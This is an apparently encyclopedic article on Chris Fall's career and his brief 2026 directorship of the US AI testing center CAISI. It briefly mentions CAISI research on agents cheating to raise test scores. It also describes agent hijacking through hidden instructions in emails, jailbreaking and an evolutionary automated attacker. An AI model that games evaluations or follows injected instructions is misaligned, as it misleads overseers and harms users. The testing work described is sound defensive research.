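# Chris Fall at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation: his career, his appointment in April 2026 and his three months as director

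## The government's AI testing center before April 2026

Chris Fall, an American scientist and research manager, directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center for artificial intelligence, from late April 2026 until he resigned on 20 July 2026. The center's staff measure what the most advanced AI models can do, look for weaknesses relevant to national security, and write guidance for others who run such tests. When Fall took over, the center was a small office with a broad assignment and no enforcement power.

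CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST describes itself in *Our Leadership Team* as a "non-regulatory agency". The head of CAISI ranks below NIST's director, who is also an under secretary of commerce and ranks below the Commerce Secretary. Howard Lutnick has been Commerce Secretary since early 2025.

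### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most American developers keep such models on their own servers and sell access to them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. CAISI's staff can download an open-weight model from a Chinese company without asking the company, but they need OpenAI's permission to examine one of its unreleased models.

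Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix faults or delay the launch.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that block such requests before an answer reaches the user. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway, for instance by presenting a request for attack code as a scene in a novel. Testers write jailbreaks themselves because a model that refuses a direct request may still answer an attacker who keeps trying.

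### Origin as the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration created the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its purpose, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, was to carry out work that President Biden had assigned to the Commerce Department in an executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its first director in February 2024. Kelly said the institute's mandate was to develop guidelines, evaluate models and do fundamental research, and she hoped to make it a long-term asset.

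The institute's most important early achievement was getting access to companies' AI models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 that let its staff test their models, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The institute also worked with its British counterpart, and NIST still lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation by the two among the center's publications.

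The institute was vulnerable because it rested on an order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in his first week back in office. It survived, but Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May 2025 that it had been absent from an AI summit in Paris and had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Two unnamed sources told Axios that a new name was coming, and one of them had seen a draft press release that kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. A few weeks later, Lutnick announced a different name from the one in the headline, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "Safety".

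### The June 2025 renaming

Lutnick announced in early June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), he justified the change partly by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This criticism fits the institute's record poorly, because the institute had no regulatory power and the companies whose models it tested had agreed to the tests.

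Lutnick also wanted the center to evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. In a passage that CIO Dive quoted, he said the department would use its expertise to understand fast-developing systems and to find vulnerabilities and threats in those built "in the U.S. and abroad". His argument still supported testing models with security in mind.

The center kept much of its work, including testing, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told the agency's outside advisers in slides dated 10 June that the center would continue to operate within NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements to match the center's new directives.

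The larger changes were in emphasis and foreign affairs. Nextgov reported that under Kelly the institute had prioritized reducing the risks of models, worked on watermarks to identify synthetic content, and sought common ground with allied governments. Lutnick's center was to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It was also to examine adversaries' AI systems and check them for hidden backdoors and foreign influence.

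Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the announcement as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement reported by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This is about right for the testing work. By September 2025, the center had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, in partnership with the UK institute, to find security flaws in the companies' systems, and both companies had publicly described the resulting fixes (NIST, 2025). Carson's description fits the center's diplomatic work less well, because the center had a new assignment to argue against other governments' rules.

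### The mandate

A briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), sets out the duties that Lutnick gave the center. A longer version stands on the center's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the name that the center took after Fall had left. Taken together, they require the center to:

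- act as industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing and research;
- reach voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators;
- lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
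- work with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community, on methods and on tests;
- help to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and represent American interests abroad.

In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policies and added a lot of work for an office of CAISI's size. According to the committee, the plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also gave the center a role in protecting critical infrastructure, preparing the government for AI incidents and drafting security standards for data centers.

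NIST (2026) described the center's testing in slides presented to its advisers on 27 March 2026, a month before Fall's appointment. Staff ran automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For more sensitive subjects, the center chaired a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and several departments. The center also ran "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models and had already published findings on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

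Some of the most original work concerned AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email to its user, and the agent follows them as if the user had written them. To study this, CAISI's engineers built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an automated attacker that uses an evolutionary method. It tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The system measures how much searching it takes to break a given model, which a fixed list of known attacks can't do. The center's staff had concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will hold up against an attacker who adapts.

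The center's staff had a related worry about capability tests, and published research on how agents cheat to raise their scores. In March 2026 the center was also working on several guidance documents, including a draft on how to run automated evaluations so that others can check and repeat them.

### What the center cannot do

CAISI cannot license a model, delay its release or take it off the market. No other federal body had a general power of that kind when the center got its new name. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer of 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

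CAISI has no veto and also depends on developers for access to their models and permission to test them. NIST's March 2026 slides describe memoranda under which developers give the center privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that its staff may jailbreak the models and probe them for security problems. Without the waiver, a thorough test would break those terms. The two sides share results in confidence, which gives companies a reason to take part but leaves outsiders to rely on what the center chooses, or gets permission, to publish.

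The number of companies that had signed by then is not quite certain. The slide lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". UK AISI is the British institute, and GSA is the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency. The "3" could refer to three developers or to the three kinds of partner listed. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have signed by then. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

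The center's duties were also not set by statute. A Commerce Secretary had rewritten them in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and another could do the same. This is one reason Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a bill in January 2026 to establish the center in law.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about half of one percent of the $1.85 billion that its parent agency, NIST, received. Congress set the $10 million as a maximum, using the words "up to" in the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. According to Transformer, the center had about $15 million available for the year because it could also draw on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer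 also reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

The administration wanted the center to grow. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked for $16 million on top of the center's base of $11 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST expected to publish eight rapid testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the target as $28 million, while the submission gives $27 million. They seem to differ because the submission counts the increase from a base already adjusted for inflation.

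NIST gives no separate staff count for CAISI. The submission shows 93 positions for artificial intelligence in 2026, but that figure covers all of the agency's AI work. It also itemizes the 34 posts NIST wanted to add. The scientists and engineers among them would earn about $144,000 to $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later told a House hearing that the experts the center needs could easily make more in the private sector. He favored bringing them in for limited tours of duty and said this would take more money.

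### Who ran it before April 2026

Kelly led the institute for a year. Raimondo had given her a senior team that included Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. It also included Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he was still at the center in the summer of 2026. Kelly left in early February 2025, soon after the change of president, and Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction open.

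Official documents are much less clear about the fourteen months that followed. Burkhardt's slides from June 2025 present the new center and seven changes in NIST's leadership, but the changes do not include a director for the center. At the advisers' meeting in March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced its work. NIST had no permanent head either, and the minutes of that meeting still list Burkhardt as acting director (NIST 2026). The center may have had an acting director during this time, but neither set of slides names one.

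Fall succeeded Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who held the job for four days in April 2026. Some reports wrongly name David Sacks, the investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Fall's predecessor. Sacks had a great deal of influence over AI policy, but his post was in the White House, and CAISI reports to the Commerce Department through NIST. He left that post in March 2026 to co-chair, with Kratsios, the president's council of science and technology advisers, as PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair* describes.

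## Fall's career in government science, up to early 2026

When Fall took over CAISI, he had spent about sixteen years in and around government science, mostly managing other people's research. Before that he was an academic neuroscientist.

### Academic work

Fall has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in neuroscience, both from the University of Virginia, and an MBA from Northwestern University. According to his official Department of Energy biography, *Dr. Chris Fall*, he held postdoctoral fellowships at the University of California at Davis and New York University. He then started a laboratory at the University of Illinois at Chicago, where he belonged to the departments of bioengineering and of anatomy and cell biology.

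Fall studied how neurons produce energy and how a cell's energy production relates to its signaling, The Scientist reported in 2018. He has written 24 peer-reviewed research papers and four chapters and review articles, according to *Chris Fall, Ph.D*, a biography from Oak Ridge Associated Universities.

Fall also worked on the side as a senior scientist at Informed Simplifications, a startup that specialized in computational methods for neuroscience. After he moved to Washington, he also did some research and teaching at Georgetown University as visiting faculty in computer science, according to an early biography from the Office of Naval Research. His biographies do not connect either job with AI.

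### The Navy and the White House, 2010 to 2017

In his *Opening Statement* (2017) to a Senate committee, Fall said that he and his wife, Sandra Wilkniss, had come to Washington about eight years earlier for one-year fellowships in science policy. The statement is misdated. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Donaldson, Evans, Fall and Simmons Nominations* (2019) gives the hearing date as 26 June 2018, so he must have arrived in about 2010.

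The fellowship took Fall to the Office of Naval Research, which funds scientific research for the Navy, much of it at universities. The office dates from 1946, and Fall described it as the first federal agency to fund science. Some reports of his later appointment wrongly place it in the Energy Department. He worked there on innovation strategy, at first on loan from his university. He told the senators that the Navy "cleverly convinced" him to stay by taking him to an aircraft carrier at sea.

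He ran international liaison for the office from 2012 to 2013 and was then deputy director of research, in charge of education and workforce programs, until 2014. These dates are from Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

In 2014 the Navy lent him to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates science policy across the government. He worked there from August 2014 to 2017 (Ambrose, 2018, *DOE R&D Nominees Face Senate Committee*). Fall arrived under President Obama as assistant director for defense programs and stayed into President Trump's first term. For about half of that time he also led the National Security and International Affairs Division, which had no Senate-confirmed head. By his own account, his team coordinated science policy for the intelligence agencies and on homeland security, biosecurity, nuclear security and cooperation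 with other countries.

He went back to the Navy in 2017, briefly managed its basic research and served as acting chief scientist. His biographies list seven years or more at the Office of Naval Research and three at the White House, but these periods overlap because the Navy had lent him to the White House. He probably spent four or five years working at the Navy office.

### ARPA-E and a slow confirmation, 2018 to 2019

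In January 2018 Fall became principal deputy director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the Energy Department agency that tries to turn new research into commercial technology. ARPA-E had no confirmed director, so he ran it. He was responsible for the whole agency and all technology issues in its programs, according to a speaker's biography from Stony Brook University.

Fall admired how ARPA-E worked. In written answers to senators, published in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Dr. Christopher Fall* (2018), he wrote that Congress had given it unusual powers. It could hire outside experts for fixed "tours of duty", and its research money did not expire at the end of the year. It also pushed decisions down to the level where they were most effective. He wanted to bring some of this culture to his next job.

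President Trump nominated Fall in May 2018 to direct the Energy Department's Office of Science. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, was pleased that the president had chosen a scientist. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, asked how to stop American technology from leaking to competitors. Fall replied that, in his personal view, the country ultimately had to "out-innovate and out-compete", because trade measures and other short-term steps work less well in science, where information moves easily. He added that the intelligence agencies could use more resources to follow basic science and technology abroad.

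In his written answers, Fall said only "Yes" when asked whether he would protect the Office of Science from political interference. When Senator Tammy Duckworth asked whether he would oppose a proposed 14 percent cut to the office's budget, he replied that he would defend the administration's budget and its reorganization plans. He also promised to give the energy secretary honest counsel and to defend the secretary's positions. Nominees usually give answers like these, but his committed him to defending decisions even if he had argued against them.

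The Senate did not act on Fall's nomination in 2018. The nomination lapsed in January 2019, the science policy news service FYI reported, and the Senate did not confirm him until May 2019. Before then he had also been a senior adviser to the Department of Energy's undersecretary for energy, according to the department's Office of Science.

### The Office of Science, 2019 to 2021

The Office of Science was by far the largest organization he led. It is the country's biggest funder of basic research in the physical sciences, and in 2020 it had a budget of about $7 billion. It was responsible for ten of the department's 17 national laboratories and supported tens of thousands of scientists, students and staff. It also ran 27 "user facilities", large instruments such as X-ray sources that outside researchers can use (Fall 2020, *Testimony of Hon. Chris Fall*).

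Others were responsible for much of what the office did in these years. Fall had told the Senate that his priorities would be the ones his superiors had already set, including supercomputing, AI and quantum information science. Congress gave the office more money after the administration had asked for less. Steve Binkley, a career official who had led the office for more than two years before Fall arrived, stayed on as a senior deputy. From April 2020, Binkley's duties included determining how much money and how many staff the office needed.

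Supercomputing was the most prominent program Fall inherited. An exascale computer performs a billion billion calculations per second, and in January 2020 the office was building three with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Fall expected the United States to have one before China did, according to the House Science Committee's transcript of a hearing that month. He considered software as important as the machines. His office was paying to rewrite scientific programs that he said had come from a "cottage industry" to make full use of the new hardware.

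The office's programs had $71 million for AI and machine learning in fiscal 2020, about one percent of its budget but seven times what CAISI received in 2026. When Fall testified, the office had not yet decided exactly where all the money would go. He wanted AI to sort the mass of data from scientific instruments and to help operate particle accelerators. He was "particularly excited" about making the laboratories cheaper to run by applying AI to purchasing, staffing and energy bills.

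Fall also took part in the White House groups that coordinated AI policy across agencies. He told the committee that it was hard to say whether the United States or China was ahead. He said China had more AI researchers and was collecting more data on people, in ways that Americans rejected on principle. All this work gave him experience with how the government buys AI, builds computers for it and competes with other countries over it. His testimony did not cover how to test whether a model is dangerous.

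His own decisions are easier to see in the quantum research centers. Congress had called for them, and the office wrote the terms of the competition. It required each bid to come from a consortium and gave credit for backing from universities and from state and local governments. Fall said in an interview, *DOE Science Director Chris Fall on the Present and Future* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2020), that partners with "meaningful skin in the game" cooperate better. The office chose five centers, each led by a different national laboratory.

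The department also reorganized the office's top management in April 2020. Fall later said he had "stood up" one of the new units, for international cooperation. Another coordinated work on quantum science, AI, microelectronics and biosecurity. A department spokesperson said the new offices mostly took over existing activities and would not necessarily bring major changes in staffing (Thomas 2020, *DOE Office of Science Shuffles Top-Level Management*).

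The international unit also dealt with security, because the department was trying to stop rival governments from appropriating its research. The department barred laboratory employees from talent recruitment programs sponsored by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and drew up a "risk matrix" of sensitive technologies that limited the laboratories' work with partners from those countries. Dan Brouillette, first as deputy secretary and then as secretary, issued the guidance, and Fall carried it out. Fall told the House committee that the office had not yet imposed such rules on universities, and that agencies should act together so that researchers did not face different rules from each one. He also said that China was a "juggernaut" in science and that the United States could not shut it out forever.

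MITRE, the research organization that hired Fall next, credited him with leading the Energy Department's response to the COVID-19 pandemic (MITRE 2021). His official biography of December 2020 does not mention this, and MITRE gave no details. His comments at the time were mostly about the damage to research careers. He told Thomas and Ambrose that he did not want to take money from existing programs to help scientists whose grants or job offers the pandemic had disrupted, and would rather wait to see whether Congress provided more.

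Fall's most personal project was probably "Labs of the Future", an exercise in which he asked what the national laboratories would look like if the country were building them from scratch. Much of the early discussion was about rules, especially for hiring. He complained that in government "you can't do anything unless the law says you can".

### MITRE, 2021 to 2025

MITRE is a nonprofit that runs six research and development centers for the federal government. It announced Fall's appointment as vice president for applied sciences on 1 December 2021. He was responsible for about 1,100 engineers, scientists, analysts, clinicians and strategists, most of whom presumably worked in the five "innovation centers" that he oversaw:

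- life, physical and health sciences;
- transportation;
- economics;
- acquisition, meaning how the government buys things;
- enterprise strategy.

He also led MITRE's research in emerging technologies, which the company listed as quantum computing, materials, synthetic biology and space. AI was not on the list. A profile from the Washington think tank CNAS, *Dr. Chris Fall*, adds biosecurity and lists him as a member of its task force on biotechnology. These descriptions indicate the size of his portfolio but give almost no information about his decisions.

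Fall joined several boards and advisory bodies in this period. In March 2024 he became a director of CRDF Global, which Cooper (2024) describes as a nonprofit cybersecurity organization. Its chief executive hoped that Fall would help it expand its work on global security and development. MITRE's *Chris Fall* also lists advisory or board roles with the Council on Strategic Risks and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that hired him in October 2026.

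Accounts differ on how long he stayed at MITRE. Bennet gives three years, which would mean he left around the end of 2024. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, gives "nearly four years" and cites Fall's LinkedIn profile. Hansen's figure is more likely to be right because it comes from Fall, and it would mean he left around the autumn of 2025.

### Adviser at the Commerce Department

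Fall's last job before CAISI was senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Bennet. The deputy secretary, Paul Dabbar, had been the Energy Department's undersecretary for science during President Trump's first term and was one of the superiors whose priorities Fall had promised to follow. Fall may have come to the Commerce Department through Dabbar, though neither man has said so on the record.

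It is unclear exactly when Fall joined Commerce. If the LinkedIn dates are right, he is unlikely to have started before the autumn of 2025, and he was there by April 2026. He also seems to have worked for himself for a while, because the ORAU biography calls him a consultant and describes his MITRE job as a past one. The advisory post was therefore probably short, perhaps only a few months. Hansen's article on Fall's appointment to CAISI does not mention the post and gives MITRE as his most recent job.

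### How well this prepared him for CAISI

Fall was well qualified for the part of the job that involved other agencies. At the White House, he had coordinated science policy among many of the same departments and intelligence agencies that CAISI had to work with. He knew the national laboratories, which have expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological threats that CAISI, a small office at NIST, could not build itself. He had also testified to Congress about a budget roughly 700 times CAISI's.

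That last comparison makes his experience look a little more relevant than it was. The director of a $7 billion office has experienced deputies to run the programs, while the head of a small center has to deal with individual projects and hires. His time at ARPA-E was more useful, because Kratsios later recommended the same kind of short-term hiring for CAISI. But Congress had given ARPA-E its hiring powers, and it had not even passed a law establishing CAISI.

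Fall's biographies list no publications on evaluating AI models and no jobs in which he tested them. His papers are in neurobiology and bioengineering. He was involved with AI mainly as a research funder, and he left the Energy Department in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and most of the systems that CAISI was set up to examine. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Hansen that Fall brought "the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models. His record is much stronger evidence of leadership than of special knowledge of those models.

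Fall had not come from model testing, though how much this mattered is debatable. Kelly had not either, and she relied on technical staff such as Christiano, who was still at the center when Fall arrived. Fall could do the same for routine work. If a company or a senior official disputed a result, he was in a weaker position, because he would have to take his staff's word on whether the test was sound.

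## April 2026: Collin Burns is removed and Fall is chosen

The Commerce Department's first choice to run CAISI in April 2026 was Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Burns had the job for four days at most, and the department chose Fall to replace him before the week was over. The two main accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had properly started.

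### Burns and what he would have brought

Burns had spent his career on the technical side of AI. According to Hansen, his LinkedIn profile lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic from December 2024. Earlier, he helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was for several years a standard measure of language models' knowledge. At OpenAI, he was the lead author of a 2023 paper on "weak-to-strong generalization". The paper tested whether a weak model can usefully train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

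This was close to CAISI's work. Unlike Kelly or Fall, Burns could have checked a disputed result himself. He presumably also knew how OpenAI and Anthropic staff examined models before release.

Burns's time at Anthropic was also a fair ground for objection, regardless of the administration's quarrel with the company, because CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. Federal ethics rules generally keep a new official out of specific matters involving an employer he left within the past year, unless his agency authorizes him to take part. Burns would have needed either that authorization or a deputy to handle matters involving Anthropic, which would have been manageable but awkward.

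The conservative press was already writing about conflicts of interest involving Anthropic. On 17 April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, had hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that the article influenced the decision about Burns, but it suggests how his appointment might have looked to Republicans.

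### The week of 20 April

The Washington Post published the better-known account on Friday 24 April. According to its unnamed sources, Burns began work on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday 23 April because of his ties to Anthropic. In Hansen's summary of the story, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House "realized" that he had worked for the company.

If this is right, Commerce had appointed Burns without making sure the White House knew about a job listed on his LinkedIn profile. That would be a failure of coordination and would not mean Burns had hidden anything.

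The other account came out a day earlier, on the Thursday itself. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, that Commerce had picked Burns but chose Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Her sources were also unnamed. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told her the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this account, Burns was not fired as director, and the White House had no part in the decision.

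The disagreement over whether Burns had started is smaller than it looks. New federal employees usually spend their first days on paperwork and briefings, so he could have begun on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. A note at the foot of Mitchell's article says the story had earlier stated that Burns "would leave CAISI", but doesn't explain the change. The original wording fits the Post's version better than the corrected one because it implies that he had already joined. Burns had probably started work in some form, though he can hardly have had time to direct anything.

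Later reports have not settled the point. In its article on Fall's departure in July, MeriTalk counted Burns as a CAISI director who had resigned. On the same day, Mitchell (2026) still wrote in *SCOOP* that the administration had "initially picked" Burns.

The more important question is who made the decision and why. The Post's sources blamed the White House and gave a motive, while the Commerce official presented the change as the department's own choice and gave no reason. Both accounts could be partly true, since the White House may have insisted on the removal and left Commerce to carry it out and announce a successor. Commerce also had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a routine choice between candidates. In the comments Mitchell reported, the official did not deny that Anthropic was the reason. Mitchell wrote that hiring Burns would have been significant because he had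 just come from a company at odds with the administration.

Many later accounts make the Post's version sound better confirmed than it is. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure," citing the Post and a PCMag article in a footnote (Khanna, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported the same four days and the same motive as fact, without giving a source. MeriTalk credited the Post. None of these adds a new witness, so the evidence for the motive is still mainly what unnamed people told the Post.

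Even so, Burns's connection to Anthropic is a plausible reason for his removal. Commerce had presumably looked at his qualifications before choosing him, and it had no time to become dissatisfied with his work. Something else most likely changed officials' minds, and no one has offered another explanation.

The date Fall took over is also slightly uncertain. Commerce named him as the next director in its statement to Mitchell on 23 April. Hansen, writing after NIST had confirmed the appointment by email, said Fall was selected a week after the Post's story. That can't be right, because Mitchell had reported the selection the day before the story appeared. The later date may be when Fall began work or when NIST answered Hansen's question.

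### Why a job at Anthropic mattered

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Pentagon since February. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models without restriction, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

The conflict escalated on Friday 27 February, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies*). Late that day Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk". This label marks a supplier as a danger to the systems that depend on it, and the Pentagon can use it to exclude a company from contracts.

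The two sides were still negotiating when Hegseth made his announcement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was on the phone with Anthropic at that moment, suggesting that it allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans, according to an unnamed person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said it would fight the declaration in court.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court for Northern California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues (the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses the ruling). Burns arrived at Commerce less than four weeks later, while the litigation between his former employer and the administration was still going on.

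Fortune (2026) later argued that the quarrel also arose because Anthropic, unlike nearly every other major technology company, had deliberately chosen not to flatter or appease the White House. Fortune published this at the end of June, after Commerce had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, so it was explaining more hostility than had been visible in April. If Fortune is right, officials may have objected to Burns because they doubted his loyalty, in which case keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic would not have satisfied them.

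The president's February order concerned Anthropic's products, so hiring a former employee did not obviously conflict with it. But Commerce was about to put someone who had recently worked at Anthropic in charge of the office that tests AI for threats to national security, two months after the Pentagon had called the company such a threat. It is easy to see why someone at the White House would object on learning of the hire.

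### Mythos Preview

By April the administration also badly wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced it early that month, and it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, explained that it was especially good at finding several weak spots across a complex system and combining them to break in. A flaw that is harmless alone may be serious when combined with others. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to only about 40 organizations.

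The British AI Security Institute's tests supported the company's caution. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 16, 2026* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

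Even three successes in ten is alarming, because an attacker with a model like this can try again and needs to succeed only once. But the exercise was a simulation, and it does not show how the model would do against a real company whose security staff were watching for an attack.

CAISI existed to assess models with these abilities, so the choice of director became more important. The model also made the ban on Anthropic harder to keep. According to The Innermost Loop, federal agencies were quietly getting around the ban to test Mythos for cyber defense, and the Treasury Department was seeking access to look for vulnerabilities. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was already using the model.

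Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to this concern and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. On 17 April, the Friday before Burns is said to have started, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Wiles would meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The White House later called the meeting "productive and constructive". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos.

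Within a week, the White House held friendly talks with Anthropic's chief executive and, if the Post's sources are right, removed an official for having worked for him. Hostility to the company alone does not explain this well. One possibility is that different people were responsible. Bessent and Wiles wanted to talk to Anthropic, and others at the White House may have disagreed or not known about the talks. Another is that the talks made Burns's position more delicate, because his office might have to assess the model under negotiation. The administration could want Anthropic's model and still not want a former Anthropic researcher to judge it. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

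### Why Commerce chose Fall

Commerce's only stated reason for choosing Fall was his "scientific leadership". Its spokesperson said he would ensure that America led the world in evaluating frontier models and advancing technical standards that protect national and economic security. The department gave the same sentence to Mitchell and Hansen. The department called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no limit on his term.

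This fits Fall's record but does little to explain why Commerce chose him. The department didn't say why it preferred a research manager to a specialist in language models, or why it had preferred the specialist a few days before. If scientific leadership had been the main requirement from the start, Burns would have been a strange first choice, because nothing in his known career involved running a large scientific organization.

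No published account describes how Commerce or the White House made the decision, so any further reasons can only be inferred from Fall's career. The most persuasive is that he had no known job at an AI developer. If officials removed Burns because of his connection to Anthropic, they would have looked for a successor who could not cause the same problem. A director with no such connection would also have been able to take part in decisions about all the companies CAISI tested.

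Fall was also available. He already worked at Commerce, and officials needed someone quickly. The department had a replacement to announce the day Burns reportedly lost the job. An outside search could hardly have moved that fast unless Fall was already a candidate.

Fall's service in President Trump's first term probably helped too. A new appointee's background had just surprised officials, so someone whose record they already knew would have reassured them. Mitchell mentioned this service when she introduced him to her readers, which suggests she thought it was the most relevant fact about him for a conservative audience.

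These inferences explain why Fall was acceptable and convenient, but they explain much less about why Commerce chose him over other officials with similar records.

### Reactions to the change

Khanna's letter, dated 13 August, is the most formal criticism. Khanna was by then the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party. He called Burns a "respected AI researcher" and cited Burns's removal and Fall's resignation in July as evidence that Commerce could not give CAISI stable leadership. He wrote that "many believe" the motive for the removal was hostility to Burns's former employer, and he asked Lutnick to give the specific justification by 1 September.

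Khanna was mainly concerned with CAISI's work on Chinese models, and he did not compare the two men's qualifications. Straight Arrow News also treated the episode as turnover, writing in July that the administration had lost its third AI testing chief in about a year. It presumably counted Kelly, who had left about seventeen months earlier.

Even so, the case that CAISI lost technical expertise is strong. The technical staff stayed, but they would have stayed under Burns too, so removing him left the center with one fewer expert.

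Commerce publicly justified the change with its statement about Fall's leadership, but other arguments also supported it. A director from outside the industry could deal with every developer without being suspected of favoring a former employer. Fall also knew how to get things done in Washington, while Burns had never, as far as is known, held a government post. The department could reasonably have preferred Fall if it wanted an administrator to represent CAISI and leave the testing to its staff. It would have been wiser to decide this before offering Burns the job.

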